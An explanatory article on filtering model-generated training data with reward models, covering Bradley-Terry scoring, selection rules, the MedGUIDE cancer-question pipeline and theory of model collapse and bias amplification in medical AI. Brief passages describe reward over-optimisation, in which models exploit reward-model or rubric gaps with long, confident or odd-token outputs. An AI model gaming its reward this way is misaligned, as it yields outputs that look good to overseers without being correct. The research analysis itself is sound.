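# Reward-model filtering of generated training data in medical AI: model collapse and bias amplification

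## How a reward model selects generated training data

Reward-model filtering is a way of preparing training data for a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) after another. One model generates a large number of texts. A second model, the reward model, gives each text a numerical score, and the developer discards the low-scoring texts and trains on the rest. The reward model learned from examples rated by people, often experts in the subject, so its scores serve as a cheaper substitute for their judgement. Text or images that a model produces for use in training are called generated data, or synthetic data in much of the literature.

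Filtering generated data with a reward model appeals to developers mainly because it is cheap. Lambert (2025) estimates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and an automated one less than a cent. In medicine, privacy rules also restrict the use of patient records, and specialists' time is expensive. But a model trained on model output can inherit mistakes and pass them on, and researchers disagree about how far filtering prevents this. Much depends on what the score measures and how developers use it to select data.

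### From prompt to next round

The developer starts with a list of prompts, the inputs a model responds to. A medical prompt might be a patient's history followed by a question, or the findings of a chest X-ray with an instruction to write the conclusion. For each prompt, the model generates several candidate responses. It picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature near zero, the candidates are almost identical, so the filter has little to choose between. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common range and reports that successful projects use 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

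The reward model then reads each candidate together with its prompt and gives it a single score. With five prompts and four candidates each, the developer has 20 scores, and a selection rule decides which responses to keep. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small, chosen dataset. This adjusts the model's parameters so that the selected responses become more probable given their prompts, just as if a person had written them. The rejected responses have no influence on the training. Most AI papers call this procedure rejection sampling, a statistical idea that *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces to John von Neumann in 1951.

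The fine-tuned model can generate the next batch of candidates. One cycle of generating, filtering and training is a round, which many papers call a "generation"; some rounds omit the filter. Between rounds, the developer can replace earlier data with the newest output (replacement) or add the new output to everything already held (accumulation). The real-data share is the fraction of a round's training data that comes from people or patients. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that earlier theory predicted either collapse or stability, depending on the mix of real and generated data.

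Human judgement can enter this loop just once, when raters label the examples for the reward model. After that the loop runs almost automatically, which is attractive but also a weakness, because an error in the reward model's scoring in round one will still be there in round ten. As a simple control, Lambert proposes running the same pipeline but selecting the same number of responses at random. If training on the top-scoring responses gives no better result than training on the random ones, the scoring added nothing on that set of prompts.

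### Turning preferences into numbers

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer, which gives a single number for the whole response instead of a probability for every possible next token. They are usually trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. Raters find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

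To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out, came into AI from the matching of players in games. It gives every response a hidden score r and makes the chance that a person prefers the first response to the second depend only on the difference between their scores:

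P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose the first response scores 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^−0.8) is about 0.69, so the scores imply about a 69% chance that a person would prefer the first. Equal scores imply 50%, and a gap of 3 implies about 95%.

Training works backwards from the recorded choices. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice:

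loss = −ln P(preferred response wins)

If the rater chose the first response in the example, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the rater chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training narrows it by more. Over many thousands of comparisons, the gaps between scores come to reflect how often people prefer one kind of response to another.

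Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both still gives 69% (11.2 against 10.4). This complicates filtering, because raters compare two responses to the same prompt and the loss does not tie the scores for one prompt to those for another. A score of 0.9 for a response about high blood pressure and a score of 0.6 for one about a rare tumour may not be on the same scale. The same network produces both scores, which makes them somewhat comparable in practice, but the training does not guarantee it.

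A single score also combines qualities that a clinician would judge separately, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is kind. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes cyclic preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. For example, raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone. Sun and Shen defend the Bradley-Terry formula by arguing that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several candidates, but not for a rule that uses the size of the scores.

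### Selection rules

Lambert works through a small example with five prompts and four candidates each. The table shows the scores and what two common rules keep.

| Prompt | Scores of the four candidates | Best-of-N keeps | Top five overall keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
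| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | nothing |

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of the N candidates for each prompt. Lambert reserves the name for choosing an answer to show a user, with no training afterwards, but the selection step is the same. The method keeps an answer for every prompt, even when all the candidates are bad. A larger N makes the selection stricter. The best of four candidates lies in the top quarter of the model's output, and the best of 30 lies in roughly the top 3%.

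The top-fraction rule pools all the responses and keeps the highest-scoring share. In this example it keeps five responses, as the other rule does, but two are for prompt 3 and none are for prompt 5. If prompt 5 were the only one about an uncommon disease, the training set would no longer cover that disease, and the reason might only be that responses to that prompt tend to score low. Developers can avoid this by ranking responses within each prompt. *Helios* (2025), a report on a language model for the energy industry, describes sorting the candidate responses to each question by reward score and fine-tuning on the top few.

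A threshold keeps every response above a fixed score, however many there are. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 keeps the same five responses as the top-five rule, and lowering it to 0.6 keeps eight, with at least one for every prompt. *FineInstructions* (2026), a very large set of generated questions and answers, used a small judge model to grade each pair from 1 to 5 and kept those with a 4 or a 5. A threshold makes most sense on a scale like this, where each grade has a written meaning. It is harder to justify for Bradley-Terry scores, because their zero point is arbitrary.

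The last rule is random choice weighted by score. Ferbach and colleagues use it to describe the users of image generators, who often see four versions of a picture and pick one. The probability of picking candidate k is e^(r_k) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the candidates. For prompt 1 in the table, the four probabilities are 32%, 22%, 26% and 20%, so even the lowest scorer is picked one time in five. Multiplying all four scores by ten raises the highest scorer's chance to 86%. The rule is therefore close to best-of-N when the scores are far apart, and keeps more low scorers and more variety when they are close together.

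### Programs, judges and distances

A reward model is one kind of verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects a sample. Different kinds of verifier fail in different ways, and it is not always clear from a paper which kind was used.

A program can check a generated answer only if it has a correct answer to compare it with. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other agents in the physical world, the developers sampled four attempts at each question and required the final answer to pass an automatic correctness test. Style and length don't affect the result of such a test, but it doesn't check the reasoning before the answer.

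*CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) filters generated prompts rather than responses, using different methods for tasks with and without a definite answer. For tasks with a definite answer, a model attempts each new problem several times, and the filter discards the problem if the majority answer differs from the one stored with it. This tests only whether two model-generated answers agree, and both can be wrong. Open-ended tasks have no stored answer to compare against, so a reward model scores several responses to each prompt, and the lowest score becomes the prompt's score.

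An automated judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade outputs, without training it as a reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts such judges as a type of reward model, but the distinction matters because an automated judge needs no ratings from experts in the field. The developer can give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, which lets people inspect the basis for the grade. The survey warns that a gap in the rubric produces misleading grades and can be exploited by a model in training. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. A tired doctor's errors vary from one answer to the next and partly cancel, whereas an automated judge repeats the same error across the whole dataset. One documented bias is self-preference,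 in which a judge tends to grade its own output higher than that of other models.

A filter can also select generated samples by their distance to real data, without using anyone's preferences. The developer converts real and generated samples into lists of numbers that capture their content, and keeps the generated samples that are close to real ones. This protects against drift by removing output unlike the real data. However, the filter can keep a convincing false statement because it is very close to a true one, and may discard a correct description of a rare disease because few real samples are close to it.

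Reinforcement learning also uses reward scores, but differently from filtering. The model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model, making better-than-average responses more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable. The algorithm repeats this over thousands of small batches of new output, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Filtering uses the score only to choose which responses to keep. It discards low-scoring responses without training the model against them, and the fine-tuning step does not use the scores. Filtering also produces a dataset that a person can read, audit and mix with real records. Both methods shift the model toward higher-scoring responses, and Ferbach and colleagues proved that, as the number of candidates grows without limit, repeated filtering becomes equivalent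 to reinforcement learning on the same score.

### A medical filter step by step

In *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined a reward model with automated judges to sort generated medical text. They wanted to produce multiple-choice questions that test whether a language model follows cancer guidelines. They started with 55 decision trees for 17 cancers from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. Each path through a tree describes a kind of patient and ends in a recommended next step.

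OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the paths through each tree, and people checked the list. Fourteen language models, from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1, then wrote patient histories to fit the paths. The answer options for each question were all the end points of its tree, and the correct answer was the end point of the path used to write the history. This produced 16,000 questions.

Li and colleagues then recruited six raters, whom they call medical experts. The paper lists one third-year medical student and five young researchers in biology, stem cells, genetics and epidemiology, most of them graduate students. None was a practising oncologist. They rated 500 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on five clinical criteria: whether the patient is plausible, the decision is useful to test, the decision path is sound, the history matches that path, and the marked answer is right.

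Li and colleagues used those 500 questions to train a reward model with five outputs, one for each criterion, starting from the openly available Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Because the raters had given grades rather than comparisons, training minimised the squared difference between predicted and actual grades instead of using a Bradley-Terry objective. The model's scores are therefore on the raters' scale, so a threshold corresponds to a particular grade. The average squared error on held-out questions was 0.28, a typical error of about half a point.

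The reward model scored the remaining 15,500 questions. Four automated judges (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) separately graded general quality on five more criteria: clarity, internal consistency, safety, professional language, and whether the answer options differ clearly. Li and colleagues averaged the judges' grades. To check these general grades, they had four people review 500 questions, and they report more than 96% agreement.

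Each question now had ten scores. It was kept if its lowest score exceeded 2 and its mean exceeded 3. A question with nine fives and one two fails because of the two, even though its mean is 4.7. A question with ten threes also fails because its mean does not exceed 3, but one with nine threes and a four passes. The paper's formula shows a sum where the text says average. Li and colleagues must have meant the average, because ten scores above 2 always add up to more than 3, so the second condition would remove nothing if it used the sum. After filtering, 7,747 questions remained, or 48%.

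A filter of this kind selects whatever its rubrics describe. A scenario loses a point for clinical plausibility if it has "minor atypical or simplified details", and a point for clinical utility if it involves a less frequent decision. Losing one point does not by itself get a scenario rejected under these thresholds, but it would under a stricter rule. The plausibility rubric's example of a 2, a score that would mean removal, is a 25-year-old woman whose thyroid cancer has spread to her bones without earlier symptoms in the neck. Such a patient is unusual but possible, since thyroid cancer is sometimes first discovered through a bone metastasis.

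None of the ten criteria covers whether a question gives away its own answer, so a question with this defect can still score well on all ten. The paper's sample question has this defect. The patient history includes a plan to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy. The question then asks for the appropriate next step in consolidation therapy, and the correct option is arsenic trioxide consolidation.

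Li and colleagues used the 7,747 questions to test 25 language models and did not train on them. MedGUIDE therefore shows how a medical filter works but not whether filtered data improves a model. Mistakenly filtering out unusual patients makes a test easier or less realistic, but if they are filtered out of training data, the model never learns about them.

### What can go wrong, and how researchers measure it

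Model collapse is the loss of quality and diversity, starting with rare cases, when models train repeatedly on model output. Definitions vary, and *Position* (2025) is largely an attempt to sort them out. The broadest, which *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) adopts from work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, covers any progressive drift from the original data. *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on its own output until it produced little but repetition. Lambert thinks that, for general-purpose models at the leading laboratories, such failures come mostly from unfiltered training on one model's repetitive output, and that human data, varied source models and strong quality filters largely prevent them.

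Bias amplification occurs when a difference between groups grows larger than it was in the original data. Some researchers call any measurable skew a bias, and that skew can change for the better. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), models that always searched for highly probable text became less toxic than their data as they trained on their own output.

In reward over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people start to optimise for it. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a language model against the first reward model and tracked its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried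 over to the second. High-scoring responses of little value are often long and confident, and some merely repeat odd tokens that raise the score.

Model collapse, bias amplification and over-optimisation can each occur without the other two. Suppose a model trains for several rounds on its own unfiltered discharge summaries, and mentions of rare drug reactions disappear equally fast for men and women. This is collapse without bias amplification, because the gap between the sexes has not grown, and without over-optimisation, because no score is used to select the summaries. Bias amplification occurs without collapse if the summaries stay varied and accurate overall, but the share that record a pain assessment falls from 40% to 30% for one group of patients and stays at 50% for another, doubling the gap. Over-optimisation needs only a single round. If raters favoured long answers, picking the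 highest-scoring of 100 candidates yields longer answers and higher scores with no gain in correctness. Keeping the original data in the training set preserves the rare cases, and no group falls behind another if the padding is the same for every patient.

This literature often uses two standard measures, and both are poor at detecting the loss of rare cases. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each actual token, average the negative logarithms, and raise e to that average. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Because perplexity is an average, rare words barely affect it. If the name of a rare condition makes up one token in 10,000, and the model's probability for it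 falls to a hundredth of its original value over several rounds, a perplexity of 10 rises only to 10.005, provided nothing else changes.

For images the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, a network that learned to classify photographs, and record its internal numerical features. They summarise each set of features by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together, and compute

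FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Zero means that the two summaries match. Like perplexity, FID gives one number for a whole collection, so a small group of patients can disappear from the generated images with little effect on it. A network that learned from everyday photographs may also miss the faint shadow that matters to a radiologist. Neither measure compares groups, so *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tracks social bias separately from language-model quality.

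### Why medicine is a hard case

Most chest X-rays from a routine clinic show nothing urgent. A program that always reported no acute finding would agree with the radiologist on nearly all of them, but it would be worthless because it would miss the collapsed lungs and early tumours that the X-rays are meant to catch. Much of a medical model's value lies in cases that make up very little of its data.

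A filter can unintentionally reduce the share of rare cases in the training data. Suppose one candidate report in 100 correctly mentions a rare finding, and such reports score half a point lower than the others because the raters saw few of them and found them odd. With many candidates and random selection weighted by score, their share falls from 1% to about 0.6% in one round. Best-of-N selection reduces it further. If the half-point deficit is constant and the reports are otherwise equal, best-of-N never selects a report with the rare finding over an ordinary one.

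In mathematics or programming, developers can often avoid the problem by checking answers with a program, which accepts an unusual correct solution as readily as a familiar one. In medicine, this works only for some tasks, such as comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key or recomputing a drug dose from a patient's weight. A program cannot establish whether a discharge summary left out a fact the family doctor needed, or whether a radiology report should have mentioned a faint shadow. For such free text, developers rely on reward models and automated judges, which also make errors on medical material, or on clinicians, whose time the filter was supposed to save. Li and colleagues, who cite "time and resource constraints", collected clinical ratings from people for 500 of their 16,000 questions, about 3%.

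## What mathematical models predict about repeated filtering

A reward model makes the same errors in every round, so an error too small to notice at first can compound. Researchers have used simplified models of the loop to calculate where it ends. Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated filtering pushes a model toward the outputs with the highest reward. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved that when a verifier only accepts or rejects outputs, the model moves toward the centre of what the verifier accepts. Whether either process improves a model depends on how accurate the reward model or verifier is and on the number of rounds.

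### How a small difference in reward compounds

In the simplest version of the loop, the filter picks one of K candidates by random choice weighted by e^r, where r is the reward, and the next model trains only on the picks. Ferbach and colleagues assume that training is perfect, so that the new model reproduces the distribution of the selected samples exactly. The probability of a sample x in the next round is then its current probability times a selection factor:

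p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · E[ K·e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x₁)} + … + e^{r(x_{K−1})}) ]

Here E means the average over the K−1 rival candidates. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by K turns the bottom into an average over many independent draws. As K grows, that average settles at the model's mean value of e^r, which leaves

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / E_t[e^r]

Samples with an above-average e^r become more common, and the rest become rarer. After t rounds, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x)·e^{t·r(x)}, so ten rounds have the same effect as one round with every reward multiplied by ten. In the equivalence with reinforcement learning, t rounds correspond to a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the starting model, so the penalty weakens with each round.

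The same formula shows why the average reward rises. One round raises the mean of e^r by its variance divided by its previous mean, Var(e^r)/E[e^r]. The gain is large when outputs differ widely in reward and zero when they all have the same reward. Since the mean cannot exceed the maximum of e^r, the gains must shrink toward zero over repeated rounds, and the variance shrinks with them. With a finite number of candidates, K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least (K−1)/K times the variance, divided by the maximum of e^r.

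The model eventually produces only the outputs that share the highest reward, even if others score only slightly lower. The remaining outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other, so if two wordings tie for the top score and one was three times as common as the other, it stays three times as common.

A small difference in reward can make a rare presentation much rarer within a few rounds of filtering. Suppose that 5% of a model's generated case histories describe an unusual presentation of a disease, and that the reward model scores them 0.5 lower than the rest, which all score the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap corresponds to raters preferring the ordinary history in about 62% of comparisons. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of the unusual presentation by e^−0.5, or 0.61. Five rounds reduce the odds from 5 to 95, or 0.0526, to 0.0526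 × e^−2.5 = 0.0043, a share of 0.43%.

| Round | Many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, half real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 1 | 3.09% | 3.84% | 4.05% |
| 2 | 1.90% | 2.93% | 3.75% |
| 3 | 1.16% | 2.24% | 3.65% |
| 4 | 0.71% | 1.70% | 3.62% |
| 5 | 0.43% | 1.29% | 3.61% |

Choosing between only two candidates slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The decline is caused by the reward model's lower scores for the unusual histories, not by their rarity. If the model scored them 0.5 higher instead, five rounds with many candidates would raise their share from 5% to 39%, which would also be a distortion.

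The calculation assumes that the model generates the case as well as the wording. If a developer instead fixes the list of prompts and keeps one answer for each, the share of prompts about the unusual presentation stays constant, and the same arithmetic applies to competing answers to each prompt. A correct but slightly unpopular answer that the model gives 5% of the time falls to 0.43% in the same five rounds, even though the list of prompts is as varied as before.

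### Adding real data in each round

The last column of the table shows the share of histories that describe the unusual presentation when half of each round's training data is real and 5% of the real histories describe it. In the first round, the real half contributes 2.5 percentage points and the filtered half contributes half of 3.09%, for a total of 4.05%. The decline then slows, because every round adds the same amount of real data while the filter removes fewer of these histories as their share falls, and the share settles near 3.6%.

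Real data stops the collapse but does not restore the original share. Ferbach and colleagues point out that a loop with filtering cannot settle at the real distribution unless every output has the same reward. They also prove that the mean of e^r stays above its value in the real data, so the developer keeps part of the gain in reward and part of the distortion.

Their main guarantee limits how far the model can drift. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. If λ is the ratio of generated to real data, then in every round

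divergence from the real data ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K−1)), provided that λ < 1/(K−1)

The condition requires the generated share of the data to be below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates. More than half of the data must therefore be real with two candidates, more than 75% with four, and more than 96.7% with 30, the top of the range that Lambert calls common. The worked example does not meet this condition, because it assumes an unlimited number of candidates and its half real data is not quite enough even for two. Its share still settles, but the direct calculation shows this, not the theorem.

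Even where it applies, the bound gives little protection to rare cases. With four candidates and 80% real data, λ is 0.25 and the bound allows a divergence of up to 1.39. A model that lost the unusual 5% completely and kept everything else in proportion would have a divergence of only 0.05. Mixing in real data protects rare cases better. Whatever the filter does, a presentation's share of the mixed data cannot fall below its share of the real data multiplied by the fraction of the data that is real. In the example, where half the data is real, the floor for the unusual 5% is 2.5%. This floor holds for any number of candidates, but it is zero for a disease that does not appear in the hospital's records.

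### A reward that names no group can still favour one

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. An image generator trained on the collection's 50,000 training photographs produced 50,000 new images in each round, and the filter kept 2,500. The reward came from a separate classifier, a network that gives each image a probability for each class and labels 92% of test photographs correctly.

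In the first experiment, the reward was the classifier's probability for "aeroplane", and aeroplanes were dominant within ten rounds. The second experiment, which is more relevant to medicine, used the classifier's confidence as the reward, meaning its highest probability for any class. This reward is not tied to a particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more unequal with each round. Three independent runs gave nearly the same result.

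Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, went up, but FID got much worse, mainly because the classes were unequal. A reviewer who looked at the images one at a time would have missed the problem because individual images still looked realistic.

When real photographs made up two thirds of the training weight (λ = 1/2), the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The drift bound covers this mixture only if the filter chose between two candidates, and the paper does not give the number of candidates.

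A clinical reward model could skew its data in the same way without anyone intending it. Textbook presentations are easier to describe clearly than unusual ones, so they will tend to score higher if raters score generated histories for clarity, even though none of the rating criteria refer to a disease.

### Convergence on the verifier's centre

Yi and colleagues measure how far a model's estimate is from the truth, which a rising reward does not show. In their simplest case, the model estimates a single number, such as the average of a laboratory value. The first estimate comes from a small set of real measurements. The model then generates new measurements scattered around that estimate, the verifier accepts those inside a fixed window, and the average of the accepted ones becomes the next estimate. The main theorems extend this to linear regression, where the model estimates several coefficients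 at once.

Filtering can help because the window contains information that the first dataset lacked. If the first estimate is too low by chance, the window cuts off more of the low values than the high ones, and the average moves back up. If the window is off-centre, the same cut moves the average away from the truth. The expected squared error after one round therefore has three parts:

error = synthetic variance + verification variance + squared verification bias

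Synthetic variance is the noise from using a limited number of generated samples. Verification variance is the noise from the original real data that the filter does not remove. Verification bias is how far, on average, the off-centre window shifts results away from the truth. Generating more data reduces only synthetic variance.

To see the sizes involved, suppose that the true value is 0, single measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 real measurements. The expected squared error without any filtering is then 0.01. The window reaches 1 unit to each side of its centre, and the verifier accepts 1,000 generated samples. Applying the formula from Yi and colleagues gives these values:

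| Centre of the window | Synthetic variance | Verification variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0024 |
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0201 | 0.0213 |

A perfectly centred verifier removes almost nine tenths of the error. One that is off-centre by 0.05 removes three quarters of it, but one that is off by 0.2 doubles the error.

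Over many rounds the bias dominates. Let θ_k be the estimate after k rounds and θ_c the verifier's centre. Yi and colleagues prove that

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^{2k} · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise

for some number ρ between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks in every round, and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples grows without limit. The true value does not appear in the formula at all. A narrower window makes the estimate converge faster but does not change where it ends up.

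The outcome depends on how biased the verifier is. With an unbiased verifier, the model keeps improving and reaches the truth. With a mildly biased one, the model improves at first, then levels off or gets worse. With a strongly biased one, it ends up worse than it began. Yi and colleagues consider mild bias the most realistic case, since no verifier is perfectly unbiased.

Suppose that the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 0.2, and each round halves the distance to that centre. A model whose estimate starts at −1 moves to −0.4, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.125. Its error falls from 1 to 0.05 in three rounds and then climbs toward 0.2. A model that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.15 and 0.175, so it gets worse from the first round. The verifier is the same in both cases, so whether its bias counts as mild or strong depends on how good the model already was. A developer would want to stop the first model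 after three rounds but could not identify that point from the verifier's acceptances, because the estimate is still approaching the verifier's centre.

This result requires the window to have both an upper and a lower limit. Yi and colleagues also prove that with only an upper limit, the estimate keeps reaching lower values indefinitely. By symmetry, a lower limit alone sends it upward. Keeping every output above a certain reward score resembles using only a lower limit, so if the reward favors long reports, they get longer in every round. In the model of Ferbach and colleagues, outputs also move to an extreme because the selection never rejects an output for scoring too high.

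### What the verifier contributed in the experiments

Yi and colleagues tested their predictions on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and its strongest version was trained on 60,000 real images. In each round the filter kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images for each digit. Selecting within each digit prevented the easy digits from crowding out the hard ones.

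After 40 rounds the generator reached an FID of 21.17. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 real images scored 17.56, so filtering closed most of the gap between training on very little real data and training on all of it. Without the filter, quality fell sharply. The improvement still depended on real images, because the verifier was trained on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or declined. When the generator itself started with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved its FID, but it still prevented the severe collapse that occurred without it.

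Another measure, the negative evidence lower bound, shows how poorly a generator of this type fits real images, including the unusual ones, so lower is better. In separate runs of 50 rounds, it improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending near 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. FID kept improving during those later rounds. The digits were getting sharper while the model was getting worse at representing the full range of real handwriting. Yi and colleagues suggest that their verifier rejected a disproportionate number of the forms that are hard to generate.

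They also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that summarises news articles from the XSUM dataset. With filtering, the summaries improved at first and then levelled off, while training without a filter brought no clear gain. The verifier scored each generated summary by its word overlap with the human-written summary of the same article and kept the top 12.5%. A reward model for discharge summaries has no such reference to compare against, so the result shows what filtering can achieve with a near-ideal verifier.

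### How accurate a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a threshold for a single round of training on a task with two possible labels. Suppose that the generator gives the wrong label with probability p, and that the verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. After filtering, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones if (1−p)φ is greater than pψ. This is the case when p is below the breakdown point

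p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept labels matches the best possible classifier when p, the share of generated labels that are wrong, is below the breakdown point p*, and learns the exact opposite when p is above it. Without a filter, p* is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%. Only the ratio of these two rates matters, so a verifier that keeps 9% of the correct labels and 3% of the wrong ones works equally well if the developer can generate ten times as many samples.

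This result supports using imperfect verifiers as long as their errors are spread evenly, which may not be true for a rare disease. Suppose a verifier keeps 40% of the correct labels for such cases, because they look odd, and 80% of the wrong ones, because they name a familiar condition. If the rare disease were a separate task, its breakdown point would be 33%. A generator that mislabels 40% of these cases would be below the breakdown point without a filter but above it with this one.

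Selecting good outputs is also a separate skill from generating them. Feng and colleagues trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its single best guess was within 1% of the correct answer in 20% of cases. Its 50 candidates included a correct answer in 60% of cases, but using the network's own perplexity to choose among them found one in only 19%. A more capable model does not always select better data. In a test on news summaries, Llama-3 selected less useful training data from the output of the older Llama-2 than Llama-2 did itself.

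*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can need little outside help if the check on its answers is perfect. In the paper's procedure, the model tries each prompt several times, and a correct answer goes into the training set. If no answer is correct, the prompt goes to an outside source, such as a person, whose answers need to be right only a fraction β of the time. Each round's data is added to the data from earlier rounds. The paper proves that the model's error rate eventually falls below any chosen level.

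For 10,000 prompts, an outside source that is right one time in ten, a target error rate of 5% and a low training weight on the outside answers, the theorem requires 58 rounds with 174 attempts per prompt in each. The guarantee depends on some correct outside information and disappears when β is zero.

The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the check separates good answers from bad ones without error. The second is that the outside source correctly answers a fraction β of any set of prompts, including the hardest ones left at the end. Taken literally, the second assumption means that the source always answers the last remaining prompt correctly. In a hospital, the last prompts would be the diagnoses that specialists also find hardest.

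### Several models, hostile raters and trained filters

Later work relaxes some of the simplifications. A hospital's model might learn from the output of another developer's model, filtered according to different preferences. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train on each other's output as well as their own. They prove that both models stabilize if each round contains enough real data. They also show that the models' final rewards then differ from those of models trained only on real data by at most an amount proportional to the share of generated data.

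More filtering can nevertheless lower a model's own reward in this setting. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave one image generator a preference for warm colours and the other a preference for cool ones. They raised the share of filtered images in the first generator's training data from 50% to 60%. Its reward rose when up to 30% of its generated data came from the other model, but fell in a setting with a larger share. For an isolated model, more filtering always raises the expected reward.

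*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers raters who deliberately choose bad outputs, for example because a competitor pays them. The genuine reward still rises if it has positive covariance with the hostile reward that guides these raters, meaning that outputs that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. If the two rewards conflict, this rise is no longer guaranteed and the genuine reward may oscillate. Adding real data is not enough to protect against such raters.

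The mathematics does not depend on the raters' motives, so it also covers honest raters who value the wrong things. But the covariance is an average over all outputs. Raters who prefer reassuring reports may agree with specialists on thousands of routine cases and disagree on the few dangerous ones. The covariance would then be positive, and the average reward would rise while reports on the dangerous cases got worse.

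Another approach is to train the filter to keep the model from drifting. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) start with samples that a person or a machine has labelled good or bad. They train a small network to select samples so that each new estimate lies closer to the estimate from the good samples alone. They work this out for simple families of distributions, such as the normal distribution, not for language models. Because the filter pulls estimates toward the samples labelled good, any bias in the labels carries over to the result, as with an off-centre verifier.

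Han and colleagues say their method works with a constant number of samples per round. However, their proof assumes that the random noise shrinks to zero over the rounds, which they justify by letting the number of samples grow. The proof therefore allows the number of samples to grow more slowly than earlier theory required, but not to stay constant. With a constant number, the bound from Yi and colleagues leaves a limited error around the verifier's centre that does not disappear.

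### Where clinical text breaks the assumptions

The percentages in these examples depend on assumptions that clinical text does not meet, including perfect training on unlimited data. In the equations of Ferbach and colleagues, the share of a rare condition shrinks but never reaches zero, whereas a finite training set can lose the condition entirely. If one generated history in 10,000 describes the condition and the developer keeps 2,500 histories, the chance that none of them describes it is about 78%, even with a reward model that is perfectly fair to it. A model that trains only on its own later output then has nothing to relearn the condition from. However, a real model may forget more slowly than the equations imply, because fine-tuning rarely erases everything that a large language model learned before.

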